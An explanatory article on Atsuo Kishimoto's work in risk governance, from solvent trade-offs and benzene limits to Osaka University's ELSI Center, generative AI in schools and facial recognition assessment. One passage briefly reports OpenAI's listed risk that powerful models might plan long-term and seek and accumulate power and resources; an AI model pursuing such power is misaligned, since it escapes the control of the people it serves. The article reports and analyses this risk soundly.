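# Atsuo Kishimoto on risk governance and the ethical, legal and social issues of AI in Japan

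## From risk analysis and safety standards to the ELSI Center

Atsuo Kishimoto (岸本充生) is a Japanese risk analyst who studies how societies decide whether a substance or a technology is safe enough to use. An economist by training, he spent sixteen years estimating the health risks of chemicals and the cost of reducing them, and later turned to data, artificial intelligence and privacy. When Osaka University opened its Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues (ELSI) in April 2020, he became the center's director. ELSI are the non-technical questions that arise when people use a new technology, such as who is liable for an accident or whether a system treats some people unfairly. The abbreviation began as the name of an American research program that, according to Osaka University's *ELSI Co-creation research utilizing knowledge from the humanities and social sciences*, started in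 1990 alongside the project to decode the human genome.

Kishimoto received his doctorate in economics from Kyoto University in 1998 and joined the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute, that year. There he worked on risk assessment and the economics of environmental, safety and health regulation. He moved to the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy in 2014, then to Osaka University in 2017 as a professor at its Institute for Datability Science, which became the D3 Center in 2024. *社会技術共創研究センターのご紹介と趣旨説明* (Kishimoto, 2024), a slide introduction to the ELSI Center from July 2024, lists him as the center's director and a division head. Osaka University's *KISHIMOTO Atsuo*, an undated staff profile from 2024 or later, lists him as a professor at the D3 Center and as unit leader and deputy divisional director at CiDER,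 the university's infectious disease center. It also lists him at the ELSI Center but gives no title, so it is unclear whether he still directs that center in late 2026.

### Risk, and what it means to be safe

In a talk at the Science Council of Japan, *科学技術イノベーションとエマージングリスク*, Kishimoto (2020) treats risk as a product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For example, an earthquake is a hazard, the people who live where it strikes are exposed to it, and their vulnerability depends on how easily their houses collapse. He uses "risk" when looking ahead to an event and "damage" when looking back on it. When the cause is malicious, he speaks of a threat instead of a hazard, and of security instead of safety. A pollutant leaking into drinking water is a safety problem, but someone poisoning the water is a security problem.

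Kishimoto takes his definition of safety from Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. The 1999 edition, which he cites, defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to live with in the circumstances, so a product can be safe while some risk remains. The first revision in fifteen years changed the wording to "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Kishimoto and Hirai (2015) examined this change in *On the Change of the Definition of “Safety” in the ISO/IEC Guide* and concluded that the meaning seems to be the same, since a footnote gives "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

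In the University of Tokyo's *Qualtifying Safety and Security with Risk Concept*, an interview from his years there, Kishimoto discussed who decides what is acceptable. He recalled a Japanese company that developed a cleaning robot early but shelved it because it could not guarantee complete safety. The robot might bump into the family altar, knock over the candles and start a fire, or it might fall downstairs onto an infant. He calls this the "what do we do if something happens" syndrome. He argued that nobody can prove a new product is 100% safe, but a company can show that it carries no unacceptable risk if there is a procedure for doing so. In his view, the Japanese have treated safety as an outcome, while the international consensus is that it results from a process.

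In the process Kishimoto has in mind, analysts estimate the risks, costs and benefits of several scenarios, and stakeholders then discuss the scenarios until they reach a consensus. The estimation step is close to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses from a measure, as far as possible in one unit such as money, to see whether it is worth taking. He did not think that "society" should decide what is acceptable, because acceptability varies from person to person and over time. That is a reasonable worry, but he gave no rule in the interview for what to do if stakeholders such as a robot maker and the parents of the infant cannot agree, which might well happen.

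### Risk trade-offs

Reducing one risk can leave people worse off if it creates another. Economists and lawyers call this a risk trade-off, and Kishimoto (2013), in *Redefining safety in the era of risk trade-off and sustainability*, makes it central to his redefinition of safety. He starts from the observation that visible risks have fallen. The remaining risks are less visible and more uncertain, each further reduction costs more, and countermeasures have turned out to create risks of their own. His largest example is climate policy, where measures against global warming, including geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), may raise acute or chronic health risks. He calls for a common platform for debating different kinds of risk across wider areas and longer periods. An assessment that covers only the regulated substance will miss the risks of its replacement,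 and one limited to the factory's region or the next ten years will miss risks that appear elsewhere or later. The comparison also has to include benefits.

AIST made such a comparison for industrial cleaners, the solvents that factories use to remove grease from parts. The comparison was part of a project on chemical trade-offs that ran from 2007 to 2011, according to AIST's *Risk Tradeoff Assessment Documents*. Kishimoto was the first of six authors on a 2010 report about the cleaners. The English summary, AIST's *Risk Trade-off Assessment Document* (2021), lists no authors but gives the full calculation. Firms had been cutting emissions of listed substances by switching to unlisted ones, and nobody had a method for checking whether the risk fell.

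In one scenario, every user of the chlorinated solvent dichloromethane in the Kanto region, around Tokyo, switches to the hydrocarbon n-decane. Dichloromethane can cause cancer, while AIST judged the direct health risk of n-decane in outdoor air negligible. But the switch would produce more ozone in the air, and ozone raises death rates.

AIST estimated the change in emissions and fed it into an atmospheric model. In the model, averaged over where people live, dichloromethane in Kanto's air fell by 0.87 micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³), or 63%, and ozone rose by 0.018%. To estimate the effect on cancer, AIST multiplied the fall in dichloromethane by the population and by the unit risk, which is the extra chance of cancer from breathing 1 µg/m³ of a substance for life, and divided by 70 years. The switch prevents 0.00075 cancer cases a year, or about one every 1,300 years. For ozone, AIST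 used the rise in the death rate per unit of concentration and the number of deaths in an ordinary year, and estimated 0.36 extra deaths a year, or about one every three years.

Cases and deaths are still not comparable, since a cancer may take away many years of life and an ozone death perhaps only days. AIST therefore converted both into lost years of life. It counted about ten years for each cancer case but could only give a range for each ozone death, from three days to one year. The median result is a net loss of 0.021 years of life, with a 90% range from a loss of 0.28 years to a gain of 0.005. More than 90% of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much life is lost in an ozone death. The avoided cancers save 0.0075 years of life, which divided by 0.36 ozone deaths is about eight days per death. If ozone deaths shorten life by more than that on average, the switch does more harm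 than good.

When n-decane replaces trichloroethylene, which forms more ozone, cancer cases fall by 0.014 a year and ozone deaths by 0.40. Whether hydrocarbon cleaners are safer than chlorinated ones therefore depends on which solvent is replaced. A unit that recovers solvent vapor cuts emissions by 65% without increasing ozone, but for dichloromethane it costs about 190 billion yen for each year of life saved, compared with 2.6 billion for trichloroethylene. The health benefits alone do not seem to justify the cost of any of the dichloromethane measures.

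All the effects are tiny, with an estimated loss of less than 0.001 years of life per person whether or not firms switch. AIST assumed that every firm in Kanto would switch at once, and meant the exercise to illustrate the method rather than to judge a real substitution. A more awkward limit is that a comparison in years of life needs data on how a substance affects people, and firms often replace a well-studied substance with one that hardly anyone has studied. Even for the two chlorinated solvents, AIST inferred the effects on the liver and kidneys from a comparison with vinyl chloride and cadmium, whose effects on people are better known.

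### How a number comes to stand for safety

Most people never see a calculation of this kind, only a limit. A reference value (基準値) is a number, such as a permitted concentration, that separates acceptable from unacceptable in a safety rule. Kishimoto wrote a popular book about these numbers with Michio Murakami, Takashi Nagai and Kyoko Ono. *Kijunchi no Karakuri* (基準値のからくり, 2014), roughly "the workings of reference values", has parts on food and drink, the environment and accidents.

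The journal *Indoor Environment* reviewed the book in *基準値のからくり* (2015). The reviewer mentions that the authors call themselves reference-value nerds, and picks out their question of why Japan sets the drinking age at twenty. The immediate answer is that adulthood began at twenty when the book came out. The authors then ask why adulthood began at twenty, which takes them away from any finding about alcohol and health. According to Isotope News' *基準値のからくり* (2015), the prologue argues that subjective estimates and assumptions play a very large part in reference values, and that conventional science alone cannot set them. The magazine's reviewer, writing for readers who work with radiation, gives a recent example. Specialists know that one millisievert a year does not mark the border between safe and dangerous, yet many people treated food above the limit derived from it, 100 becquerels of radioactive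 cesium per kilogram, as if it held a lethal dose of poison.

Japan's air standard for benzene shows the scientific and the social ingredient side by side. Benzene, a component of gasoline and exhaust fumes, causes cancer, and scientists know of no threshold below which it is harmless. Any limit above zero therefore leaves some risk, and somebody has to choose how much. The arithmetic is a single division:

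permitted concentration = tolerated lifetime risk ÷ unit risk

Sakai (2022), in *Glossary*, gives the figures for benzene. The European office of the World Health Organization (WHO) used studies of exposed people to estimate a unit risk for leukemia of 6 in a million per µg/m³. If the tolerated risk is one extra cancer in 100,000 lifetimes, the permitted concentration is 0.00001 ÷ 0.000006, or about 1.7 µg/m³. Japan's standard is based on the same tolerated risk but permits an annual average of 3 µg/m³. This implies a unit risk of 0.00001 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 in a million, a little over half the WHO figure. On the WHO's estimate, someone who breathed air at the Japanese limit for life would have a leukemia risk of 1.8 in 100,000.

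The disagreement over the science thus changes the limit by less than a factor of two. The choice of a tolerated risk, which toxicological studies cannot settle, can change it much more. Using the WHO's unit risk, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 allows 17 µg/m³, while 1 in a million allows only 0.17 µg/m³. The limit also has less legal force than many people assume. The Ministry of the Environment's *環境基準及び指針値について* defines an environmental standard as a level that is desirable to maintain to protect health and the living environment. The ministry also has a separate class of "guideline values", which can cover substances with less reliable hazard data, such as 1,3-butadiene.

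Nagai and co-authors returned to the subject in *世界は基準値でできている* ("the world is made of reference values") (Nagai 2025). The National Diet Library's catalog names only Nagai, so it is unclear whether Kishimoto contributed. According to the publisher's summary, the book covers a wider range of dividing lines, including the definition of adulthood, the height of a safe levee and the line between men and women.

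Kishimoto criticized his own field on the grounds that a number made for one purpose can mislead when used for another. In a 2007 talk on where the assessment of chemical risks and benefits should go, *化学物質のリスクとベネフィットの評価はどこに向かうべきか* (Kishimoto, 2007), he used a hypothetical carcinogen with a unit risk of 2 in a million. At a tolerated risk of 1 in 100,000, its reference value is 5 µg/m³. The unit risk is deliberately cautious because it describes sensitive people at the 95th percentile, which is appropriate for a limit meant to protect them.

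If the three million people in a city breathe air with 4.5 µg/m³ of the pollutant, multiplying the individual risk by the population gives 27 cancers over a lifetime. A measure that cuts the concentration by a third prevents nine of them, or 0.11 a year over 80 years. If it costs 100 million yen a year, each prevented cancer costs about 890 million yen. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 27 is based on treating all three million residents as unusually sensitive. The real expected number is lower, so the measure prevents fewer cancers than calculated and each one costs more to prevent. The 890 million yen therefore can't be fairly compared with the cost of preventing a traffic death. Kishimoto argued that for trade-offs and cost comparisons, analysts should use central estimates, show the uncertainty as a distribution, and express harm in a common unit such as quality-adjusted life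 years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

Kishimoto concluded that if the right method of risk assessment depends on its purpose, officials ought to have a say in the method. He thought it best for one person to handle both risk assessment and risk management where possible. Textbooks usually advise keeping assessment, which is science, separate from management, which is policy, so that officials do not interfere with the findings. His approach carries the risk that officials will choose a method to get the result they want. He told his audience that the approach had already met resistance in the United States. The White House's budget office had proposed guidelines with many of the same ideas in January 2006, and a year later a National Academies review called them fundamentally flawed and recommended withdrawing them.

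### Emerging risks and the gap between science and policy

Chemicals with known unit risks are easier to manage than risks that nobody has yet listed, which Kishimoto (2020) discussed in *How to Identify and Manage Emerging Risks*, published in December 2020. The paper's Japanese title describes an emerging risk as a new finding that somebody has to discover and then use. He had presented the argument that September in his talk at the Science Council.

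Kishimoto argued there that such risks arise in different ways. Sometimes the source of harm is new, or people notice it for the first time, as with acrylamide in food or the threat of solar flares. Sometimes society changes around an old hazard, as when the 2011 tsunami struck nuclear plants, petrochemical complexes and a population that depended on cars, combinations that had no precedent. And sometimes people change their minds about what deserves protection, so that harassment, inequality or a loss of privacy comes to count as harm.

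He then asked why institutions are slow to act on risks they could know about. This is partly because people respond weakly to statistics and distant events and strongly to whatever happened last, so the latest accident attracts a lot of money and rules while dangers that have not yet caused harm get almost none. Regulators also have a reason to avoid investigating a possible risk, because if it later does harm, critics will accuse them of having known and done nothing. In practice, they can hardly regulate until an accident provides the facts to justify a law. His example is the change to Japan's aviation law for drones. He also cited a 2018 Hiroshima High Court ruling on the Ikata nuclear plant, which judged the risk of a catastrophic volcanic eruption by prevailing social attitudes, noting that the state had no specific plans for one and that most citizens did not mind. Kishimoto worried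 that, by this logic, it might be better not to inform the public.

His remedy is a continuous cycle in which an institution searches for new findings, examines and ranks them, and decides whether to act. In a letter on the pandemic, *エマージングリスクとしてのCOVID-19*, Kishimoto (2020) pointed to the national risk assessments that other countries carry out. He admits one difficulty that no procedure removes, which is that when prevention works, nobody notices and the people who paid for it have nothing to show.

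Finding a risk early does not settle what to do about it. Politicians often say they are "following the science", which Kishimoto regards as an illusion. Scientists have a duty to admit what they do not know, but officials have to decide anyway. How high to build a seawall is an example of what the physicist Alvin Weinberg in 1972 called a trans-scientific question, one that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. Such questions lie between science and policy. The letter on the pandemic asks governments to make visible each step from scientific fact to chosen measure, and Kishimoto's 2021 paper *Visualization and Bridging the Gap between Science and Policy* presents knowledge from risk research as a contribution to closing the gap. He calls the know-how for closing it "social technology" (社会技術), which includes ELSI.

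### From chemicals to AI

Kishimoto told the ELSI Center (2021) that he began with chemicals and nanomaterials, added radiation and natural disasters after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident, and then moved into AI and informatics. His focus shifted from the environment, safety and health to topics "harder to quantify, such as privacy and human rights". He takes this as a sign that people now want to protect a wider range of things. His 2020 scheme lists privacy and human dignity with life and money among the things at stake, and cyberattacks with earthquakes among the causes.

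Much of Kishimoto's earlier reasoning also applies to AI. An AI system that removes one risk may add another, as a solvent can. A threshold in an AI rule, such as the error rate at which an operator must switch a system off, would contain both an estimate and a decision about what to tolerate, and it helps to distinguish the two. The advice to settle the purpose before choosing the method applies to AI as well as to chemicals.

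The calculations used in risk analysis carry over less well. Epidemiologists can relate the amount of benzene people inhale to the number of leukemias, but there is no comparable dose of surveillance or unit risk for an unfair decision. Kishimoto acknowledges this difficulty, which he had met before in security. There he conceded that quantification was hard but still wanted officials to think in terms of risk, because they had to divide money between dangers somehow. For new technologies he relies on procedure, and he said the ELSI Center should improve the legitimacy, validity and transparency of the process by which a technology enters society.

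When he does grade such risks, he uses ranks. The assessment of Osaka University's face recognition entry system, which he presented among the center's work in 2024, scores likelihood and severity from one to four. Such ranks can show which problem to deal with first, but they cannot be added and subtracted like years of life. If one risk falls from three to two and another rises from one to two, the net change cannot be calculated, so the kind of sum that exposed the problem with n-decane is not possible here.

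## ELSI as a working method, and its use on generative AI

The ELSI program that began with the American genome project in 1990 funded research on what might happen once people could read their own genes, such as an employer turning away an applicant who carried the gene for a disease. Osaka University ELSI Center's *What is ELSI?* reports that this research received 3% of the external research budget, and later at least 5%. It also notes that the "I" in ELSI first stood for implications, and later for issues. Kishimoto (2025), in *社会技術としてのELSI対応*, a talk on ELSI as social technology, credits the program with leading to the American law against genetic discrimination. But Kubota, Raz and Minari (2025), in *Invigorating ELSI*, write that the program's impact on policy remains controversial after 35 years.

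Europeans took up the idea as ELSA, with an A for aspects. In the 2010s they developed it into responsible research and innovation (RRI), in which social consequences are considered from the start of research and development. Under RRI, researchers should anticipate the effects of their work, question their own assumptions, include other people and respond to what they learn.

The Japanese government has used the term ELSI in its science and technology plans since 2006. But Kishimoto recalls that researchers used it mainly in the life sciences, either as another word for bioethics or to mean everything except the technology. He also recalls that for a long time there was hardly any money for studying it. Kishimoto instead applies ELSI to any new technology and considers the ethical, legal and social issues separately.

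### Ethics, law and society as separate norms

In Kishimoto's scheme, people live under ethical, legal and social norms. Ethics contains the norms that people ought to rely on. It is stable and forms the basis of law, which legislators have to keep revising in light of ethics. "Society" means something like public opinion, which changes easily. A new technology opens a gap in each of the three. Kishimoto's examples in *ELSIセンター概要説明・これまでの歩み*, from January 2023, range from the nineteenth-century camera to drones, electric scooters and non-alcoholic beer. A drinking age applies to alcohol, so a schoolchild with a can of alcohol-free beer may break no law. Many parents would still object, and it is not obvious whether their objection is ethical or just a feeling that it looks wrong.

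Kishimoto distinguishes two patterns in which complying with the law is not enough. In the first, a company obeys the law but does something unethical or that the public rejects. In the second, the law does not yet cover the technology, so complying with existing law resolves very little. He regards the second pattern as inevitable because technology changes far faster than legislators can revise the law, a gap known as the pacing problem.

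A company therefore has to work out which of the things it can technically do are socially acceptable. Kishimoto considers a use of data acceptable if it benefits people and the risk is small enough for society and for those who supplied the data. Until now, companies have mostly asked their lawyers, who look to court rulings, or their public relations staff, who watch public opinion. But when a technology is new, the law comes late and public opinion is unstable, so he concludes that ethics becomes relatively more important in uncertain times.

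This argument by elimination shows that law and opinion are poor guides to a new technology, but not that ethics is a good one, and people disagree about ethics too. Kishimoto has pointed out that people came to count harassment and the loss of privacy as harms because their values changed. Either ethics is less stable than the scheme implies, or it is hard to tell an ethical norm from a settled opinion. He calls the division rough. It is probably most useful as a reminder that a company whose lawyers have approved a product still has to consider ethics and public opinion.

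### Backlash and paralysis

Kishimoto wants to prevent two opposite failures. In the first, a company launches a product without asking, for example, how someone might misuse it, and the public turns against it. The Japanese word for such an outcry is *enjō* (炎上), "going up in flames", and he notes that it often happens to projects that use personal data.

The second is the syndrome that kept the cleaning robot off the market. Kishimoto sketches a company in which somebody asks, "What if something happens?" Managers then want to know what the ministries think and what competitors are doing. Someone remembers a similar project that caused an outcry, and someone else has to collect foreign guidelines. Research stops until everything is clear-cut, and in the end the company can do nothing new.

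He traces both failures to a lack of social technology, the know-how for closing the gap between technology and society. This know-how has to address both failures at once, because fixing one can make the other worse. For example, extra approvals might prevent an outcry, but they also give a nervous manager more reasons to wait.

In *企業活動に『責任ある研究・イノベーション（RRI）』の考え方を組み込むには？*, a talk on RRI in companies, Kishimoto says this know-how consists of concepts, tools and processes, supported by leadership, training and outside views. His main example is moving from checklists to a risk-based approach. With a checklist, staff answer yes or no to a standard that somebody else wrote, which seems to relieve them of responsibility. Under a risk-based approach, the company lists the ways its own product could do harm, grades each by severity and likelihood, and develops a process for showing that the product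 is safe.

The assessment then depends on the list of harms, since people can't grade a harm they haven't thought of. Kishimoto advises companies to assemble a varied group, study past scandals and follow the data through each step of processing. The group should also imagine different kinds of users and ask who would be unable to use the product or would suffer from it. The advice is sensible, but it includes no test for when the list is complete.

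### Where the safeguards are missing

A company can make such a list at any point in a product's life. Kishimoto divides that life into seven stages: the time before research begins, basic research, applied research, demonstration, introduction into society, operation and long-term effects. He applies the same sequence to AI and compares the safeguards in different fields. The table simplifies the comparison in his 2023 and 2025 slides.

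| Field | Research | Trial and launch | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Ethics review | Clinical trials, official approval | Monitoring after sale, hospital ethics committees |
| Companies | Ethics review, spreading | Legal and quality assurance departments | Recalls |
| University research outside medicine | Ethics review, spreading | None established | None established |
| Municipalities | None | None | None |

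Medicine is the only field with safeguards at nearly every stage. In *研究倫理審査をRRIの中核に位置づける*, Kishimoto wants to extend them from medicine to other fields, and from the start of research to the whole life cycle. He starts from research ethics review, in which a committee examines a research plan before the work begins. Researchers tend to see such review as a tiresome duty, but it is well established in medicine and follows national guidelines. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) came from Europe as an ideal of how research ought to be, and people struggle to put it into practice. Making review the core of RRI would give that ideal a procedure that institutions already know how to run. Kishimoto would then add methods from RRI and related fields, such as citizens' juries, technology assessment and foresight. He hopes this would make review something researchers want to undergo.

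The need for review outside medicine has also grown because research has moved from studying people directly to studying data about them. Researchers who use browsing histories or train-card records never meet the people they study, as a psychologist running an experiment does. The likely harms have changed from physical and psychological injury to invasions of privacy and discrimination by algorithms.

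Kishimoto acknowledges that ethics review can work badly. When he supported reviews at several universities for a government-funded project, the differences between them shocked him. The humanities and social sciences had no guidelines, experts or support for ethics review, so the result depended on who happened to be on the committee, and researchers could look for a lenient one. Advance review also suits qualitative research poorly, because such research does not always go according to plan and its ethical problems often arise at publication. This supports his second extension, though adding reviews at more stages could also worsen the paralysis he wants to end.

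According to Kishimoto, municipalities have no safeguards at all. The Osaka University ELSI Center's working reports, *ELSI NOTE*, include a later one by Kishimoto and Fumiko Kudo on media coverage of AI for assessing child abuse, with Mie Prefecture as one of the cases.

Kishimoto asks whether universities' own use of AI in teaching and administration may be advancing without anyone noticing. This can happen because ethics committees examine research plans, and a department that buys a grading tool or automates an office has none to submit. The university can therefore introduce a grading tool for everyone without the approval that a professor may need to test it on twenty students.

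The ELSI Center at Osaka University partly fills this gap. According to its annual report for fiscal 2024, *年次報告書 2024*, members meet the university's digital transformation office every two weeks. Besides assessing the face recognition entry system, they listed the risks of digital student and staff cards before the launch in January 2025 and reviewed the terms of use. This arrangement requires a university to have an ELSI center and a digital office willing to talk to it.

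### Mercari

The center's longest-running example of review in a company is its work with Mercari, which runs a Japanese marketplace app for secondhand goods. Mercari's research arm, mercari R4D, began joint research with the center in September 2020, five months after the center opened. The work has produced an application form for R4D's internal ethics review, which is the subject of ELSI NOTE 40 (April 2024). It has also led to a journal paper by two of the center's researchers on the trade-offs in writing AI ethics principles with industry. In July 2025 the partners were due to open a joint laboratory inside the center. The university already had 24 such laboratories with companies, but none in the humanities and social sciences.

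Kishimoto explains that companies acquire know-how and trained staff, while scholars find a rich source of research topics in business. Because the work is joint research, the company has to accept from the outset that the process and results will be public, whereas a consultant would normally keep both confidential. However, the ELSI Center's account of Mercari mostly covers forms, papers and events. It gives no case in which review changed or stopped a project, so it is hard to tell how much the procedure has altered what the company does.

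### Generative AI in early 2023

The center can also work quickly. It published a survey of the issues, ELSI NOTE 26, within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *生成AI（Generative AI）の倫理的・法的・社会的課題（ELSI）論点の概観*, Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto (2023) describe events up to March 2023 and warn that the situation could look very different a week or a year later. Most of the survey's claims come from the papers and news reports they collected, so it records that debate more than Kishimoto's own views.

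They begin with three questions that people already asked about AI:

- Did the developers collect and process the training data properly?
- Is the algorithm accurate and fair?
- Are the outputs and uses of the product appropriate?

For image generators, the question about data concerns what critics call data laundering. A nonprofit gathers copyrighted pictures for research, which the law may permit, and a company then builds a commercial product on the collection without paying the artists. On fairness, the survey cites a study in which image models associated "intelligent" with men more strongly than they did "compassionate". As for use, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat had just published fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest.

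Generative AI makes new content from existing content, so it can reproduce errors and stereotypes, and it cannot draw on material that nobody has digitized. Western art dominates the internet, so an image generator's default style is Western, and adding pictures from elsewhere to the training data helps little. The technology is also general-purpose, so Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto review reactions to it in seven fields, from education to medicine.

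A column in the survey summarizes the twelve risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, the language model it had released that month. They include false information, help with weapons and cyberattacks, job losses, a race between developers that lowers safety standards, and users' excessive trust in the model. Another is dangerous emergent behavior, in which powerful models may develop new abilities, such as making long-term plans and acting on them, or seeking and accumulating power and resources.

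The column gives this last risk a single sentence and does not discuss how likely it is. That sentence reports OpenAI's assessment and does not show what Kishimoto thinks. The survey's section on the risks of advanced text systems covers different topics, such as whether society should leave such an influential technology to a private company that keeps the details secret. It also covers public misunderstanding, as when a US senator claimed that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. The survey's closing chapter reports the open letter of March 2023 that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

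The three questions don't cover emergent behavior well. Even if the training data is lawful, the algorithm fair by the usual measures and the user honest, the model might still pursue something nobody asked for. To catch that, an assessor would have to ask what the model itself can do before asking how people will use it.

### Image models and classrooms

The next study, *Situating the social issues of image generation models in the model life cycle* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023), examined image generators more systematically and combined social science with machine learning. Kishimoto is the last of its five authors, and *AI and Ethics* published it in 2024. It divides a model's life into data acquisition, design, deployment and the use of the images. This life cycle is narrower than Kishimoto's seven stages because it follows one model instead of a technology from the laboratory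 into society.

The paper considers seven groups of issues across these phases: data, intellectual property, bias, privacy, and effects on the informational, cultural and natural environments. This helps show where in the process a problem arises. For example, the makers of several earlier datasets filtered out offensive content, but for LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts, the paper lists only automatic filters for format and for the match between picture and caption. Problems can also arise in design. Developers usually train a model to produce images as close as possible to the originals, and if they optimize for quality alone, they tend to overlook fairness and cost. Finally, users post generated images online, where developers may collect them to train the next model, so a bias can be passed on to that model.

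Katirai and colleagues conclude that the risks of image models are comparable in severity to those of language models. They based this on a comparison of issues in the literature, which they searched flexibly and not exhaustively. They did not measure how often harm occurs or how bad it is, so their conclusion is a judgment that image models deserve as much attention, not a quantitative result like those in Kishimoto's work on solvents.

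In *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Kishimoto (2025) observes that older systems only analyzed students, whereas generative AI makes them active users, which increases both the risks and the benefits. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto (2025) collected cases from Japan and abroad in *生成AIの教育への導入のELSI（倫理的・法的・社会的課題）を考えるための国内外ケース集* (ELSI NOTE 57, August 2025).

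Many of them concern cheating. At the University of California, detection software wrongly flagged a student's essay as AI-written. Her file's editing history cleared her, but a record of the investigation remained, and she had to disclose it when applying to law school. In one study, AI detectors flagged 5% of texts by native English speakers and 61% of those by non-native speakers. A tool meant to make grading fairer can create a new unfairness for people with little power to contest it.

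The evidence on learning is mixed. In an experiment with high school students, those who had unlimited help from a GPT-4 tutor did better for a while, but in an exam without the tutor they scored below students who had never had one. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers scored about the same on the exam as those who had no tutor. One analysis found that both GPT-4o and human graders gave lower marks to essays by Black students, which suggests that the model had reproduced a human bias. Parents often hear little about the AI their children use at school and have no say in it.

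Wakabayashi and Kishimoto write that the introduction of generative AI into schools cannot be stopped. They conclude that the discussion has to cover what education should be, as well as the risks of the tools. They hope that people will rediscover the parts of teaching that AI perhaps could replace but should not, although they do not name those parts.

### Does ELSI work challenge technology policy?

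Critics of ELSI in Japan object to remarks like that last one. *ELSI is Our Next Battlefield* (2021), by Mikami, Ema and two other scholars of science and society, argues that the Japanese government treats ELSI as a set of problems to clear away so that society can benefit from innovation. In its view, social scientists then become service providers to a policy that others have already set, and this division of labor lets scientists leave the social side to somebody else.

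Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, makes a similar case about AI, using official documents and interviews with three members of government committees. For example, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set up an ethics committee after putting a robot maid with a broom on the cover of its journal. The guidelines that followed in 2017 did not mention sexism, and the committee's chair assured members that the guidelines would not take effect immediately. Wright concludes that ELSI in Japan reacts to technology and makes it easier to introduce, and he calls the result ethics-washing.

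Both criticisms are about national policy, but parts of them also apply to Kishimoto's center. His diagrams show technologies having to clear hurdles on their way into society, which takes their adoption for granted. The center has worked with nine companies since 2020. It also takes part in the government's Moonshot program, whose promise to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050 is one of Wright's main targets.

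Kishimoto's practice offers a reply to the critics' complaint that ethics comes after the engineering, since he wants review to begin before the research does. In slides for a Moonshot symposium, published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST, 2019), he spoke of filling the "policy vacuum" from the side of society as well as that of science. He also described how Genome Canada, a public funding body, required every large project to include social research. Some of the social research teams had no real connection to the project they worked in. Others were fully integrated, which he described as the most rewarding arrangement but a challenging one. Integrated teams come close to the collaborative role that Mikami and colleagues want for social scientists. However, scientists often worry that ELSI work will delay their research, according to an article from Keio University.

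The reply is weaker on the power to refuse. A drug regulator can withhold approval. A center working as a company's research partner can advise, publish and end the partnership, but it has no authority to stop a launch. Kishimoto includes moratoriums and restrictions on research among the tools that ethics review could adopt, but does not say who would impose them on a company that disagreed.

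## Assessing facial recognition and cameras in public places

Kishimoto cites a 2014 plan to study crowds with about 90 cameras in the Osaka Station building as one example of a lawful project that still failed. He told Inui (2023), in an interview for a magazine on university management, that the cameras would record the routes individuals took through the building. The organizers expected no trouble because they would not identify anyone. After the press reported the plan, people feared being tracked, and the organizers called it off. Kishimoto said a committee of lawyers and other outside experts later found no legal problem, but a severe lack of explanation and publicity.

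The organizer, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), wanted to measure crowds so that staff could guide people out in a disaster. NICT planned to convert the video into numerical features, erase the video immediately and give the building's manager only statistics, such as how many people crossed a third-floor passage in an hour. It would film the public for one week per season for each of three methods of analysis, a total of 84 days a year. Before that, it would test the system at night on a few dozen volunteers, which it considered doing jointly with Osaka University.

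These precautions did not fully address the public's worry. The stored features let a computer recognize the same person at different cameras and reconstruct their route, so passengers could still fear being followed even if the organizers truthfully promised not to learn their names. Better publicity might have calmed people, but it would not have shown that the risk was small enough to accept. Kishimoto's later work on facial recognition tries to provide a procedure for showing that.

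### From ten questions to a score

The procedure came out of joint research that the ELSI Center began in July 2022 with NEC, a Japanese electronics company that sells facial recognition. Tanaka, Kishimoto and colleagues described the first stage in October 2023. They studied three services that NEC was testing in the resort town of Shirahama. An airport display greeted registered visitors, another scored people's smiles, and shops took payment by face and sent customers coupons based on their purchases. In workshops, scholars and outside experts such as lawyers invented typical users and non-users and discussed how each service would affect them.

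The result was a list of ten questions, with 36 detailed points beneath them. The first is whether the service needs facial recognition at all. Others cover whether the operator collects only the data it needs, what happens to people when the system makes a mistake, and whether the service is fair to people who cannot or will not use it.

Few of these questions have a yes-or-no answer, so the partners turned the list into a graded assessment of the kind Kishimoto recommends to companies. They finished a prototype in December 2023. The prototype follows the international standard for a privacy impact assessment (PIA), which an organization carries out before introducing a system to examine how the system's use of personal data could harm people.

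### The entry system at Osaka University

The center soon had a case at its own university. Osaka University wanted to simplify its mixture of keys, cards and handwritten key ledgers, so it installed NEC's face recognition at 27 places on its campuses for a trial starting in June 2024. Use was voluntary, and the old card keys would still open the doors. Kishimoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) published their assessment in June 2024 as ELSI NOTE 43, *大阪大学における全学DX推進施策のリスクアセスメント*.

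They first checked whether a full assessment was worth the time and money, and decided it was, because the system was new to the university, used photographs of faces and affected many kinds of people. They left out cybersecurity, which the university handled separately, and possible later uses such as library loans and attendance records.

The method starts from what people want to protect. The list runs from health, safety and property to privacy, dignity, freedom, time, convenience and personal relationships. It includes subjective harm, such as an unpleasant experience, as well as harm that an outsider can measure. The team then set four levels of impact and four of likelihood. For privacy and human rights, they used these guides:

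| Level | Impact, as mental distress | Likelihood, as share of people affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Irreversible damage | 50% or more |
| 3 | Damage that needs treatment | 10% or more |
| 2 | Temporary damage | 1% or more |
| 1 | Slight discomfort | Under 1% |

The score for a risk is its impact multiplied by its likelihood, and ranges from 1 to 16. The university must act on a risk that scores 8 or above. It should reduce a risk that scores 3 to 6 as far as possible, and may leave a risk that scores 1 or 2 alone. For example, temporary distress for a tenth of the users scores 2 × 3 = 6. If half of them suffer it, the score rises to 8 and the university must act.

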